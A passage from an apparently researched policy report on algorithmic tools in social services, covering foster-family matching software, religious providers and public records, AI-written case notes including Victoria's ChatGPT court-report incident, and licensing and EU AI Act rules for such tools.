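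The researchers then studied a Florida agency that switched to caseworker-driven search in 2018 and has since used a technology platform for most of its searches. They don't name the platform, but the Family-Match website cites their work as evidence for its own tool. They used records of nearly 10,000 children across the state to predict how soon each of the agency's 300-odd children would have been adopted under ordinary methods, given the child's demographics and disabilities. Within three years, the agency had completed 44.9 percent more adoptions than predicted. In a second analysis, the agency's children who were still waiting at any given time were adopted at a rate 54 percent higher than those elsewhere.

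That is a large difference in a state where, in the comparison data, only 49 percent of such children were adopted within three years. But the agency wasn't chosen at random, and it may have had better staff or more families. Dierks and colleagues say they can't attribute the whole difference to the search method. Even if the method caused it, the study doesn't test whether high-scoring pairs do better than low-scoring ones. The study also cites an experiment with more than 1,000 children in which skilled recruiters working without such a platform made an adoptive placement 1.7 times as likely.

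Adoption-Share supports the score with figures on disruptions, which are adoptions that fall apart before they are final. Velasquez writes that it reports a disruption rate of 13.6 percent among 696 Florida placements, compared with an estimated 34.4 percent for similar children. That would mean about 95 disruptions instead of 239, a reduction of 60 percent. The Family-Match website presents this as a "60% improvement in placement stability over the national average." On the same figures, however, the share of placements that held was 86.4 percent instead of 65.6 percent, an improvement of about a third. The website credits its stability figures to an analysis by Setrakian and Gonzaga, the tool's designers. An outside researcher with the same records could check whether the comparison children were really similar and whether both groups were followed for equally long.

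The switch to caseworker-driven search also changes what a rejected family can do. In Florida, if an agency turns down a family's application because it prefers another family, a five-person committee must review the case. Any qualified family can still apply for any child, but a couple at the bottom of a ranked list may never hear about some children. If they don't apply, there is no refusal for the committee to review. The same gap would exist if a software company had built the list.

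### Recruitment in Virginia, matching in Nevada

Adoption-Share has kept growing. In November 2025, Nevada announced that it had adopted Family-Match for its 15 rural counties, where more than 30 children were waiting for adoption. Ashley Hall, an adoption worker there, said staff had been "at the mercy" of families finding a child's profile and asking about it. Nevada also repeated the vendor's disruption figures, but with so few children, the state will need years to gather enough placements to check those figures.

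Virginia now pays Adoption-Share for a different service, a website that recruits foster families. The state spent $338,600 on the portal, Faster Families Highway, in the year to June 2025 and budgeted the same amount for the following year. The Virginia Department of Social Services' *Annual Report on the Adoption of Children with Special Needs* (2025) records that all 120 local departments use it. Between its launch in the 2023 fiscal year and April 2025, 5,536 potential foster families entered the system. Local departments had recruited 1,240 of them and approved 221, or about 4 percent of those who entered. Some of the rest were still in the process, which typically takes three to four months after recruitment.

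The portal probably helps overworked departments keep track of inquiries, and the 221 approvals were well above the year's target of 162. But legislators fund the work to increase adoptions from foster care, and the law requires the department to report to them each year how many additional children with special needs were adopted as a result. For the portal, the department counts families instead, so legislators still can't tell whether Adoption-Share's second product has led to more adoptions than its first, which Virginia dropped because of its adoption numbers.

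### A federal order on AI and religious partners

In November 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14359, which promotes both AI matching and religious partners in foster care. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (2025), gave the health secretary 180 days to expand states' use of predictive analytics and AI to recruit and keep caregivers and to improve how children are matched with them. The secretary must also publish a yearly scorecard on the states that covers child deaths, placement disruptions, matching, and whether states form more partnerships with outside groups, including faith-based ones.

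A separate part of the order directs the secretary to address state and local policies that "inappropriately prohibit" people or organizations from taking part in federally funded child welfare programs because of their religious beliefs or moral convictions. The secretary must also seek more partnerships with faith-based organizations and houses of worship.

The order doesn't require anyone to test a matching tool, tell families about it or let them appeal. Its final section states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government, which is standard wording in such orders. The grant terms for ACF's prediction pilots provide some safeguards, but they don't cover a state that buys Family-Match with its own money.

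By May 2026, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) had done more on religious licensing disputes than on matching. According to *ACF Marks 180 Days of Action* (2026), the agency had brought together representatives of 20 states to discuss predictive risk models and published a brief on them, both to reduce entries to foster care. It had also written to 13 states whose licensing policies excluded applicants who would not affirm a child's gender identity. Massachusetts and Vermont changed their policies, and the agency said it was pursuing "next steps" with the other 11.

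In the same period, ACF withdrew 8,923 pages of guidance and cut states' annual progress report from more than 250 pages to five. Agencies will save time, but they will have little room to describe what software a state uses or how well it works.

Adoptive matching got its own program in the summer. The Administration for Children and Families' *Technology Enhanced Adoptive Family Recruiting and Matching* (2026) describes four regional centers that will work with child welfare agencies and courts to design, run and evaluate matching technology. The expected start date was September 30, 2026. The evaluation requirement is a better start than Family-Match had, although the centers will evaluate their own projects.

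States have a strong incentive to add foster homes. According to the Administration for Children and Families' *50 States Join A Home for Every Child*, participating states can replace the usual improvement plan after a federal review with one measure, the ratio of licensed foster homes to children in care. A state with 8,000 homes and 10,000 children can raise its ratio from 0.8 to 0.9 by licensing 1,000 more homes, whether or not they suit the children who need them. Churches that recruit foster parents can help raise the ratio, but the ratio doesn't measure how well a matching tool works.

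### Indiana's pilot

Indiana plans to build its own matching tool. The state's Department of Child Services says a three-year federal grant will pay for staff training, quality checks, community involvement, an evaluation, and predictive risk models based on local data (Indiana DCS, 2026). The project began on September 30. Chief of staff Harmony Gist told Focal News that the department would use the algorithm to look for patterns in successful placements and try to repeat them. Staff and foster parents would see the results through a new interface, and staff could override a match they considered unsuitable.

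The department's confidentiality rules currently limit its use of AI. Gist expects AI to become "more accessible" during the three years, so the tool Indiana eventually uses may be quite different from the one it could build today.

Nearly 11,500 Indiana children were living outside their homes in October 2026, and the number of foster homes has been falling faster than the number of children. In 2025, 228 children stayed in a department office for more than 23 hours. When a child is sleeping on a cot, a caseworker may take the first open bed. A better ranking of homes helps only if at least two suitable ones are available.

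Indiana will also have to decide what "successful" means. If it counts any placement that lasts a year as successful, the model's examples of success will include some where the child was quietly unhappy. The model will also have data only on families that past workers chose. If agencies rarely placed teenagers with single men or same-sex couples, the records would contain few examples of those placements going well, and the model would have little basis for suggesting them. This could happen in a wholly secular system, but religious rules about who may foster would make it more likely.

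### Homes without a state license

The clearest difference is in licensing. Florida allows religious children's homes to register with a private Christian association instead of getting a state license. Missouri has long exempted religious boarding homes from licensing. After former residents described abuse at several of them, the state passed a law in 2021 requiring the homes to notify the state, run background checks and meet health and fire rules. They still do not need a license.

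Child care has similar exceptions. Indiana lets churches run registered child-care ministries under lighter rules than licensed centers. Alabama exempted church-run centers too, until a 2018 law required those that take state or federal money to get a license.

These exemptions have little direct effect on software, because an ordinary license seldom covers it. But an inspector who visits a children's home can ask how staff decide whom to admit or discipline, and might discover a scoring tool that way. An exempt home gets fewer such visits. Regulators also have less leverage over it, because it has no license to suspend.

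### Whose records the public can see

Public-records law distinguishes between government and private bodies, with no special exception for religious ones. The federal Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that research data held by a private group with a federal grant were not agency records, because the agency had never obtained them. A reporter can therefore ask a federal agency for the reports a charity sent it, but usually can't use the act to get the charity's own files.

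State public-records laws vary. Florida's extends to private bodies that act on behalf of a public agency, which matters because private organizations run much of the state's foster care. But rules that protect children's files and trade secrets can still block a request for a family's score or the formula behind it. A Catholic charity would be in much the same position as a secular company doing the same work under the same contract.

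Tax law lets churches disclose less than other charities. Most sizable charities must file a yearly return with the Internal Revenue Service that the public can read, showing their income, highest salaries and largest contractors. Churches and some closely related organizations don't have to file one. If a secular charity bought matching software for $500,000, its return might name the seller. A church that bought the same software could keep the purchase private unless a public agency paid for it.

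### Religious providers with public money

The leading case on religious foster agencies is *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia* (2021). Catholic Social Services, which had long recruited and approved foster parents for the city, would not approve same-sex couples. No same-sex couple had ever applied to it, and such couples could apply to more than 20 other agencies in the city. Philadelphia stopped referring children to Catholic Social Services and said it would not renew its contract unless it agreed to consider same-sex couples.

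The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the agency, but on narrow grounds. The city's contract barred agencies from rejecting applicants because of their sexual orientation, though it let an official grant exceptions. The Court held that because the city could make exceptions, it needed a very strong reason to refuse one to a religious agency, and that it had no such reason. The Court did not decide what would happen under a rule with no exceptions.

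Under the ruling, a city can probably use its contracts to require every foster agency to test its matching tool and share the results, if the rule applies to all agencies alike. But if an official can waive the test for agencies that find it inconvenient, a religious agency that objects on grounds of conscience could argue that it deserves a waiver too.

Federal rules add some protections for the people a program serves. Under the health department's regulations on faith-based organizations, as revised in 2024, a religious group can receive grants on the same terms as others and keep its religious character. It can't spend direct federal funding on worship or religious instruction, and it must keep those activities separate and voluntary. It can't refuse to serve people because of their religion or lack of one, and it must explain these rights to them in writing. The regulations don't mention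 software, so the written notice doesn't have to tell people that a computer ranked them.

It is less clear how far such protections help adults who want to foster or adopt. In 2021 a Methodist children's home in Tennessee that received state money refused to give Elizabeth and Gabriel Rutan-Ram training and a home study because they are Jewish. State law lets private agencies decline placements that conflict with their religious beliefs. The couple sued the state, and in 2023 an appeals court ruled that their case could go ahead.

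Religious providers have also gone to court over their contracts, and counties may prefer to settle. SamSearch, a site that tracks government contracts, reports that Montgomery County, Ohio, settled a dispute with Gracehaven, a Christian foster care ministry, by extending the ministry's contract through 2027. A county that fears a lawsuit may hesitate to question a religious contractor about its software, even on matters unrelated to faith, such as error rates.

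### Churches, shelters and their data

Other documented uses are mostly for reaching people or keeping records. CarePortal, run by the Global Orphan Project, a Christian nonprofit, lets a caseworker post a family's need, such as a crib or a bed, and passes the request to nearby churches that might supply it. This can keep a child at home when the only problem is that she has nowhere to sleep. A church may also learn that the family is in contact with child protection, so what the caseworker writes in the request matters.

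Religious shelters often use tools that someone else chose. A shelter that takes federal homelessness grants generally has to join the local coordinated entry system and use the same questionnaire as secular shelters in the area. A rescue mission funded by donations can stay out of that system and set most of its own admission rules. It may not use a score at all, and if it did, no federal grant officer would oversee its use of the score.

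Churches buy a good deal of data technology. *MIT Technology Review* reported in August 2025 on congregations that use facial recognition to track who attends, and on firms such as Gloo, a Colorado company that sells churches data tools for understanding and reaching people. Someone who comes to a church for food or help with rent may not expect it to keep a profile of them. But churches use these tools for their own outreach, and there seems to be no public case in which such a profile influenced a foster placement or an offer of housing.

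The small number of cases could mean that religious charities seldom use predictive tools, or that they use them without outsiders noticing. Many are small and have neither the records nor the staff to build a model. Charities that buy one, whether religious or secular, usually have no duty to announce it.

### More foster homes, and who is left out

Religious groups have advantages in this work. A pastor can ask a few hundred people on a Sunday to consider fostering, and the congregation can bring meals and babysit for those who agree. Some parents who are afraid of the child protection agency will accept help from a church they already know. Philadelphia had called urgently for 300 more foster families shortly before it stopped sending children to Catholic Social Services.

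Some religious applicants also have reason to feel that states have excluded them. Oregon rejected an application to adopt from Jessica Bates, a Christian widow, because she would not agree to support a child's gender identity, and in 2025 a federal appeals court sided with her. Supporters of the 2025 executive order argue that a state with children sleeping in offices should not refuse a capable family for its beliefs.

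People on the other side worry about both the adults an agency turns away and the children it serves. Same-sex couples, Jews, Muslims and atheists may have to search for an agency that will take them, which is easier in a city with 20 agencies than in a rural county with one. A 2014 study by UCLA's Williams Institute found that about 19 percent of foster youth aged 12 to 21 in Los Angeles County identified as LGBTQ. For a teenager whose parents threw her out for being gay, living with foster parents who also disapprove of her could be worse than waiting longer for a home.

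A matching tool can hide the effects of these refusals. If a religious agency declines to approve a Jewish couple, the couple never enters the pool, so the software doesn't rank them. Someone who later checked the matches for religious bias would find every approved family treated alike. To find the problem, they would need the agency's records of who applied and who was turned away.

It is harder to decide whether the teenager's own profile should say that she is gay. If it doesn't, the tool could put a couple who would reject her at the top of her list. If it does, a private vendor will have a fact about her that she may have told only one caseworker, and other people who use the system may be able to see it. She should have a say in whether the agency records it, and before she moves in with any family, her caseworker should ask them directly whether they would accept a gay teenager.

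## Who checks AI that writes case notes?

The worker who signs an AI-written case note is usually the main check on it. In a British study, some social workers spent two minutes checking, while others went through every line. When a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT for a court report, neither the worker nor the manager who approved it caught a serious error. A lawyer noticed it about a week later, when the court already had the report.

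### From a conversation to a signed record

A transcription tool starts with a recording of a visit or meeting. Speech recognition software converts the recording to text, and a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, uses that text to write a summary, a list of agreed actions or an assessment. The worker should correct the draft before copying it into the agency's case system. A drafting tool uses notes the worker types in, perhaps only a few bullet points, and the model expands them into paragraphs for a letter or a court report.

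British councils can choose from several transcription products. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) lists Magic Notes, from the company Beam, and Minute, which a government team built for local authorities.

The two stages can fail in different ways. Speech recognition can get a word wrong, and it tends to make more errors for people with some accents, people with speech impediments and people whose first language isn't English. Researchers have also found more errors for speakers of African American English, which is a particular concern in American child protection because agencies investigate Black families more often. The language model can leave something out, reword it or add something nobody said. A worker who still has the recording can replay it to check a doubtful word. An omission is harder to catch because nothing in the note looks wrong.

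### How one sentence spreads through a file

Suppose the mother in the motel tells an investigator, "I can't go on living in one room." The tool shortens this to "Mother said she cannot go on." The investigator has four more visits that day, skims the summary and signs it. A week later, a colleague who has never met the mother asks a drafting tool to summarize the file for an assessment, and the tool writes that she has expressed suicidal thoughts. A lawyer then repeats this in a court report. The file now contains three documents that seem to support one another, although all three are based on the same remark about living in one room.

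The sentence could also affect a later risk score. Allegheny County's model uses coded records, not case notes. But a worker who believes the mother is suicidal may refer her to a county mental health service or open a case, and both create records that the model uses. If someone reports her again the next year, her score could be higher. Nobody seems to have documented this whole chain in a real case, though social workers have described the first step.

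Some researchers are also testing language models that read case notes. Moon and colleagues worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that worried it was keeping some families involved for too long. They ran a model on the notes to find evidence that families were progressing toward the goals in their service plans, such as a father learning to control his anger. The model could help signal progress or departures from the plan, but it failed to detect turns in a case that called for a social worker's judgment, which is where the practitioners wanted help. If a drafting tool had made the notes too positive, a model reading them might also report progress that never happened.

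### What British social workers report

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, looked at transcription tools in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Its researchers held 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organization for adult social care. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the institute found 85 local authorities using the tools in social care. Tight budgets, staff shortages and paperwork led authorities to adopt them, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*.

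Most of the social workers said the tools saved time, though estimates ranged from a few minutes now and then to half the time they spent on documents. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described the interviews in CELCIS's February 2026 webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Some workers could keep normal hours for the first time in years. One used the time to message children about things like their day at school, which she had rarely been able to do. Others said they listened better in meetings because they no longer had to type.

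Dumfries and Galloway, a rural Scottish council, reports some of the largest time savings. Its head of social work, Stephen Morgan, told the webinar that staff in a pilot with Magic Notes saved up to nine hours a week on average. The council then trained 1,100 people but made using the tool optional, and about 300 now use it regularly. Morgan thinks the records have become more detailed and accurate, which could help adults who ask to read about their childhoods. These are the council's own findings, and Morgan said that after a full year of use it would repeat its study of how staff spend their time.

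Even enthusiastic users told the institute about errors. One worker found that the tool had added signs of suicidal thinking that nobody had mentioned, and the worker removed them before filing the record. Others found wrong names. One kind of summary focused on the weather or someone's pets when the worker needed it to describe parents whose fights were distressing their child. Another worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

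Nobody knows how common such errors are, and no English council appears to have published an error rate. Bruff said councils' evaluations tend to measure time saved, although a few better-funded councils had looked at other effects and asked people with experience of care for their views. The institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch," according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. Workers make mistakes in their own notes too, so a fair test would compare both kinds of note with recordings of the same visits.

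A small South Korean trial suggests that AI scribes might fix some human omissions. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave a scribe to four social workers who support older people at home. The workers said it brought up information they had missed during interviews. That would be valuable because these records help determine eligibility for services, but the trial lasted only two weeks.

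Homelessness charities may be next. Homeless Link, which supports such charities in Britain, is adding AI to In-Form, a case management system used by hundreds of organizations. Three of them are testing the first features, according to Housing Digital's *Homeless Link tests AI to ease admin burden* (2026). Homeless Link says that frontline staff typically spend 30 to 50 percent of the day on administration, and that the tools could eventually reach tens of thousands of workers. The September announcement describes the aims of the pilots but gives no results on time saved or errors.

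### The court report in Victoria

In the best-documented failure, around September 2023, a child protection worker in Victoria used an ordinary chatbot, ChatGPT, to help write a report for the Children's Court, which was deciding how to protect a young child. The parents faced charges for sexual offenses that did not involve the child. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), later reconstructed the events in its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

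The report stated that the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed how well the parents supported the child's development. The team manager signed the report and it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a department lawyer noticed the odd language and the weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and filed a new one. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child.

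The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and sound more professional, but denied entering personal information and said they had checked the output. OVIC concluded that the worker had probably typed in names, which disclosed the family's details to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OVIC could not confirm this because the department had no way to see what staff typed.

The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them. None seemed to have distorted the risk assessment as badly as the first report. But reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from poor social work. One passage described a home with "empty pizza boxes" and "a musty odor," in American spelling. If ChatGPT invented those details, it made the family look worse than it was, and someone reading the file later could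 not tell they were invented.

OVIC held the department responsible. It found serious breaches of two privacy principles, which require an organization to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure. The department had briefed managers on generative AI but had not trained ordinary staff, written rules for using such tools or blocked access to them. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13 percent of the workforce, opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. Ten replied when the department emailed them to ask how they used such tools.

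In September 2024 OVIC ordered the department to tell child protection staff not to use such tools, block 15 named products, look for similar ones to block, and keep staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot. The department also had to confirm each step and send OVIC four progress reports. Failing to comply with such an order is a criminal offense.

The department accepted that it had breached the principles but called the case an isolated incident. Since then, OVIC has received more reports of staff at public bodies entering personal information into public AI tools. OVIC also told a parliamentary committee in 2026 that public bodies know much less about individual employees' use of AI than about official AI projects (*Question on notice*). Its answers don't mention whether the department complied with the order. OVIC now relies more on preliminary inquiries, which are faster than formal investigations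 and can resolve a problem without an order, according to the Parliament of Victoria's *Performance of the Victorian Integrity Agencies 2023/24 and 2024/25* (2026).

The required blocks ran until November 5, 2026, and no extension appears to be public. The order sets no end date for the instruction to staff, so the instruction may still apply even if the department has lifted the blocks. OVIC had said it might reconsider if language models became much better at understanding context. The models have improved a great deal since 2023, and a current one would be less likely to treat that doll as a sign of good parenting. But OVIC also objected that the department couldn't see how its staff used the tools, which a better model doesn't fix.

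### Can the worker who signs catch the errors?

Councils and vendors usually respond to concerns about errors by saying that the worker must correct the draft and take responsibility for it. Social workers generally accept this. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* found that they "assume full responsibility" for the tools but disagree widely about how reliable the tools are. The worker was at the visit and is often the only person who could know that a sentence in the draft is false.

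But careful checking uses up the time the tool is supposed to save. Checking a summary of a one-hour visit against the full recording takes about an hour. A worker with ten such visits a week would need ten hours, more than the nine that Dumfries and Galloway reported saving. Most workers check from memory, which is faster but less reliable when they are several days behind. Some who checked line by line told the institute they saved no time. A council that reports large savings should also report how long its staff spend checking.

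Before Dumfries and Galloway adopted the tool, its children's social workers were already working an average of nine hours a week beyond their paid hours. Morgan has promised not to use the savings to give staff more cases, but he said some other areas had seen an opportunity to do so. A worker with a larger caseload has less time to check each note and more families to keep track of.

None of the social workers Bruff's team interviewed thought errors were getting through in their own records, though some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. Their confidence isn't strong evidence that their checking works, because people generally don't know about the mistakes they miss. A worker may question a risk score that contradicts their view of a family, but they have less reason to question a smooth summary of a conversation they half remember.

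A manager's check helps only if it can reveal what the worker missed. Managers in Dumfries and Galloway check that records are personal to the child and don't look as though AI wrote them. That can catch generic or clumsy writing, but a manager who wasn't at the visit can't tell from a well-written record whether the mother said what it attributes to her. In Victoria, the false description of the doll contradicted an earlier passage in the same report, and the manager still approved the report.

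The public seems to care a lot about whether social workers check AI-written notes. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, surveyed carers in England. Each read about a care assessment in which the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Ratings fell sharply when no check was mentioned. With a check, the tool scored higher than handwritten notes on transparency and on gathering enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case. The carers were judging an imaginary assessment, whereas a parent under investigation might be less relaxed about being recorded and might also be afraid to refuse.

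Bruff told the webinar that it was unclear who would be accountable if an AI error led to a wrong decision about someone's care. A worker who signs a case note without reading it deserves some of the blame. But the employer chooses the tool, sets the caseload and decides whether to keep the recording long enough for anyone to check it. OVIC's decision supports putting more of the responsibility on the employer.

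### Why rules on automated decisions can miss these tools

Rules on automated decisions usually apply when software makes a decision or plays a large part in one. UK data protection law, for example, adds safeguards for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A council can argue that these safeguards don't apply because a social worker made the decision and the software only wrote the notes. The US government's grant conditions on thresholds and overrides also fit drafting tools poorly, because these tools have no threshold and deleting a sentence doesn't count as an override.

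From December 10, 2026, organizations covered by Australia's federal privacy act will have to disclose in their privacy policies certain uses of personal information in automated decision-making that could affect people's rights or interests, according to Bright Law's *Privacy update June 2026* (2026). Whether this covers a drafting tool will probably depend on how closely the tool's text is tied to a decision. State agencies such as Victoria's child protection department generally fall outside the federal act.

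Operators also have reasons to treat the tools as office software. Morgan called his council's tool "a Dictaphone and a typist." He said that when the council assessed the privacy risks, it concluded that it was collecting the same information as before, for the same purposes. That reasonably describes a word-for-word transcript. But Magic Notes, unlike a typist, selects which of a mother's sentences to keep, and it also draws up a list of actions from the conversation.

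Britain regulates transcription tools more strictly in health care than in social work. Bruff said that in health care they count as clinical devices and come under the medicines and medical devices regulator. Social work has no equivalent requirement. Some police forces ban the tools from meetings with social workers and children because they doubt the tools' accuracy, and some councils ban them from work that the law requires. The rules a social worker has to follow may therefore depend on who else attends a meeting.

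The institute wants social care regulators and councils to write common guidance for formal proceedings. Social Work England, which regulates individual social workers, has commissioned research on what AI means for its professional standards, published as *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education*. The institute also wants councils to list the tools on the UK's public algorithm register. A judge could learn from an entry that a council uses transcription software, but not whether the software wrote the paragraph in front of her. To find that out, she would need a label on the report itself, and the council would need to keep the original draft and the worker's changes.

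Victoria's regulator relied on ordinary privacy duties and didn't need a special rule on automated decisions. Those duties cover false statements as well as false scores, and UK law contains a similar duty of accuracy. In the United States, the consumer privacy laws that many states have passed generally exempt government agencies, so a state child protection department that filed a report like Victoria's might not answer to a comparable regulator.

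## Does anyone have to license these tools or their users?

No US state or English regulator appears to require a license for the software that scores families, ranks homeless people or matches foster children. The European Union will regulate some of these tools before use, but it will let most developers certify their own work. A license is permission that an authority grants in advance and can withdraw. In social services, it could cover the organization, the worker, the software, or one use of the software, such as scoring hotline calls in one county. Almost all existing licenses cover organizations and workers.

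### Organizations and workers

| | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | States license most foster homes, placement agencies and children's homes, but many have no license for homeless shelters | The inspectorate Ofsted registers children's homes and independent fostering agencies, and inspects councils' children's services |
| Worker | Many child protection caseworkers and most housing intake staff need no professional license | Social workers must register with Social Work England, but councils' homelessness officers need no registration |
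| Software | No license | No license |
| Particular use | No general permission, though some federal grants require an approved plan | No general permission, though a council must consult the data protection regulator about high risks it can't reduce |

A county child protection agency needs no license because state law creates it and grants its powers. States license the homes and private agencies that look after the children it removes, with exceptions for some religious ones. Federal foster care money depends on that licensing. Federal officials also review each state's child welfare program. A bad review can lead to an improvement plan or lost money, but nobody can close the agency.

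Many states do not require a social-work license for the caseworkers who screen calls and investigate families, and a degree in another subject is often enough. Texas has accepted applicants with two years of college and some relevant experience. Licensing affects how much protection a caseworker's power to override a tool's score offers. A licensed social worker who follows a score against her own judgment may have to answer to a licensing board, while an unlicensed caseworker answers only to the employer that chose the tool.

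England is stricter about child protection. A registered social worker must lead the inquiry when a child may be suffering serious harm, and Social Work England can remove that person from the register. Staff without the qualification can lead work with families in less serious cases. The council officer who decides whether a homeless family is entitled to housing does not have to be professionally registered. Supported housing, where residents also get help with daily life, has had little oversight. A 2023 law gave ministers the power to create local licensing for it.

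An inspector could ask about software even if the software doesn't need a license. But Ofsted said in 2025 that its inspectors do not evaluate AI tools themselves, although they may consider how a tool affects children. So an inspector might notice that a council had missed signs of neglect but not test whether the council's risk model was the reason.

### What agencies ask vendors

Agencies buy most of their tools, so the purchase is often their best chance to demand evidence. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 US public bodies, wrote a form for this purpose called the AI FactSheet. Its 23 open-ended questions cover topics such as training data, performance and independent evaluations. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 completed forms and interviews with 19 vendors and public officials.

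Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for. Twenty-two of the 39 forms got the lowest of three possible scores on training data. One vendor wrote only that a model had learned from "tens of thousands of images." Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a number. None of the reported tests used public data, so buyers could not easily compare products.

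Even a reported accuracy figure, such as one vendor's "90% response accuracy based on internal testing," can mean little. If 5 percent of the children in a county's records entered foster care, a model that never flagged anyone would be 95 percent accurate. A county buying a risk score needs to know the score's detection rate and precision on the county's own past cases, at the threshold it plans to use.

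The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. Some vendors treated the forms as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs." The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, not that the answers are accurate. Some officials weren't looking for technical detail, and one told the researchers that the important thing was whether a product solved the problem.

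These results may understate what a determined buyer can learn. The forms are voluntary and mostly public, which gives vendors a reason to hold back, and many describe products such as chatbots and software for reviewing building permits. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that agencies start with the form and follow up on vague answers. Allegheny County went much further and commissioned its own model. Larimer County, Colorado, did not get details of the weights behind its score.

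Purchasing rules may not apply if a tool is free, as Family-Match was in Georgia. A donor or university partner can also bring in software without the competition and questions that a large public contract requires.

### Conditions on federal money

Federal funding lets the government set conditions on child welfare software that it does not license. To have the federal government pay half the cost of its case system, a state can follow the rules ACF issued in 2016 for Comprehensive Child Welfare Information Systems. The state sends ACF its plans and gets approval before large purchases. It must review the quality of its data every two years and, where practical, exchange data with courts, schools and the Medicaid program. It must also build the system in parts that other states could reuse.

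Federal rules generally give the state ownership of software that a contractor writes with this money. But they exempt ready-made products that a vendor sells to the public at market prices, and a proprietary matching tool could qualify. The state would then have no right to see the formula it was paying for unless its contract granted that right.

Better data should help a model, since a wrong record can produce a wrong score, but the 2016 rules do not require a state to measure a model's precision or compare its errors across racial groups. ACF's newer grants for prediction projects require an evaluation of thresholds, but they cover only ten grantees. In homelessness services, HUD sets standards for the local databases that hold people's assessments but lets each area choose its own software.

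A funder can refuse to pay, but an agency that uses its own money or a donor's can carry on.

### What Europe counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a license, because "high-risk" systems must meet its conditions before anyone sells or uses them. An annex lists high-risk uses in eight areas. The most important entry for social services covers systems used to assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits or services, or to help grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. This entry applies to public authorities and anyone acting on their behalf, including a charity under contract.

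Housing is clearly included. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a system that ranks applicants for social housing by urgency, which is high-risk even if it only influences a human decision. Allegheny's housing model would probably be high-risk too if a European city used it. A questionnaire like the VI-SPDAT might be exempt from the requirements, even if it is cruder and less accurate than such a model, because the act does not treat a fixed set of rules written entirely by people as AI.

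Child protection scoring does not clearly fall within the entry. The draft's list of social services includes childcare, housing support and social assistance, but not child protection. Parents do not apply for an investigation, and a score that triggers one does not decide whether they are eligible for anything. But the draft also includes services that people receive without applying, and it lists being singled out for inspection among the harms the rules are meant to prevent. A score that decides which families get support at home is more likely to be covered than one that only triggers an investigation.

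The rules differ for police tools. One of the European Commission's law enforcement examples of a high-risk system is one that uses police and social services records to estimate someone's risk of domestic violence. A system that police used to score a child's risk of assault would therefore be high-risk, but it might not be if a social worker ran the same calculation on the same records. Another entry covers software that sorts emergency calls, but it concerns dispatching police, fire and medical crews, so it doesn't fit well with a report that a social worker will follow up the next day.

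The act may ban some family scoring outright. It prohibits certain kinds of social scoring, and BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reported that the ban extends to welfare agencies that use unrelated personal data. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices describe an authority that profiles families using parents' mental health, unemployment and behavior in many settings, then removes children even over minor lapses such as missed medical appointments. The ban would apply less clearly to a model that also drew on broad data, such as jail and benefit records, but led only to a conversation with a social worker.

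Developers are the first to judge which category their tools fall into. AEQUITAS, a European research project on fairness in AI, held a workshop on a proposed hospital tool for spotting child abuse and neglect. Participants concluded that the tool was not prohibited social scoring and did not directly affect people in the areas the act lists as sensitive, although it could lead to social services involvement. The system they assessed was largely hypothetical, and they said they needed more technical detail.

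The project then replaced prediction with a five-question checklist for doctors. In a small manual test, the checklist caught all 17 confirmed cases and wrongly flagged 2 of 18 others. When a language model applied it to more than 21,000 hospital records, about 5 percent were false positives. If that is a share of all the records, the model would have wrongly flagged more than 1,000 admissions for suspected abuse or neglect.

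The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights warned in *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025) that unclear classification could open loopholes. The Commission has acknowledged complaints about the benefits entry. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), it promised to watch for harmful uses that no entry covers. The Commission can add a use to one of the eight areas if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. If child protection does not fit any of those areas, lawmakers would have to change the act to cover it.

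### Who must do what in Europe, and by when

Suppose a company sells a Dutch city a model that ranks applicants for social housing. The company, which the act calls the provider, must manage the system's risks, check that the training data are suitable, document how the system works, and test its accuracy. It must design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. It then signs a declaration that the system complies, adds the CE mark found on products such as toys, and registers the system in an EU database. After the sale, it must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents.

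The city has its own duties as the operator. Before first use, it must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights and send the results to the national supervisor. It must register its use, assign trained staff to oversee the system, follow the instructions, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. A private charity that provides a public service must also do the rights assessment. If the city builds the model itself, it also has the company's duties. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full text with this year's changes.

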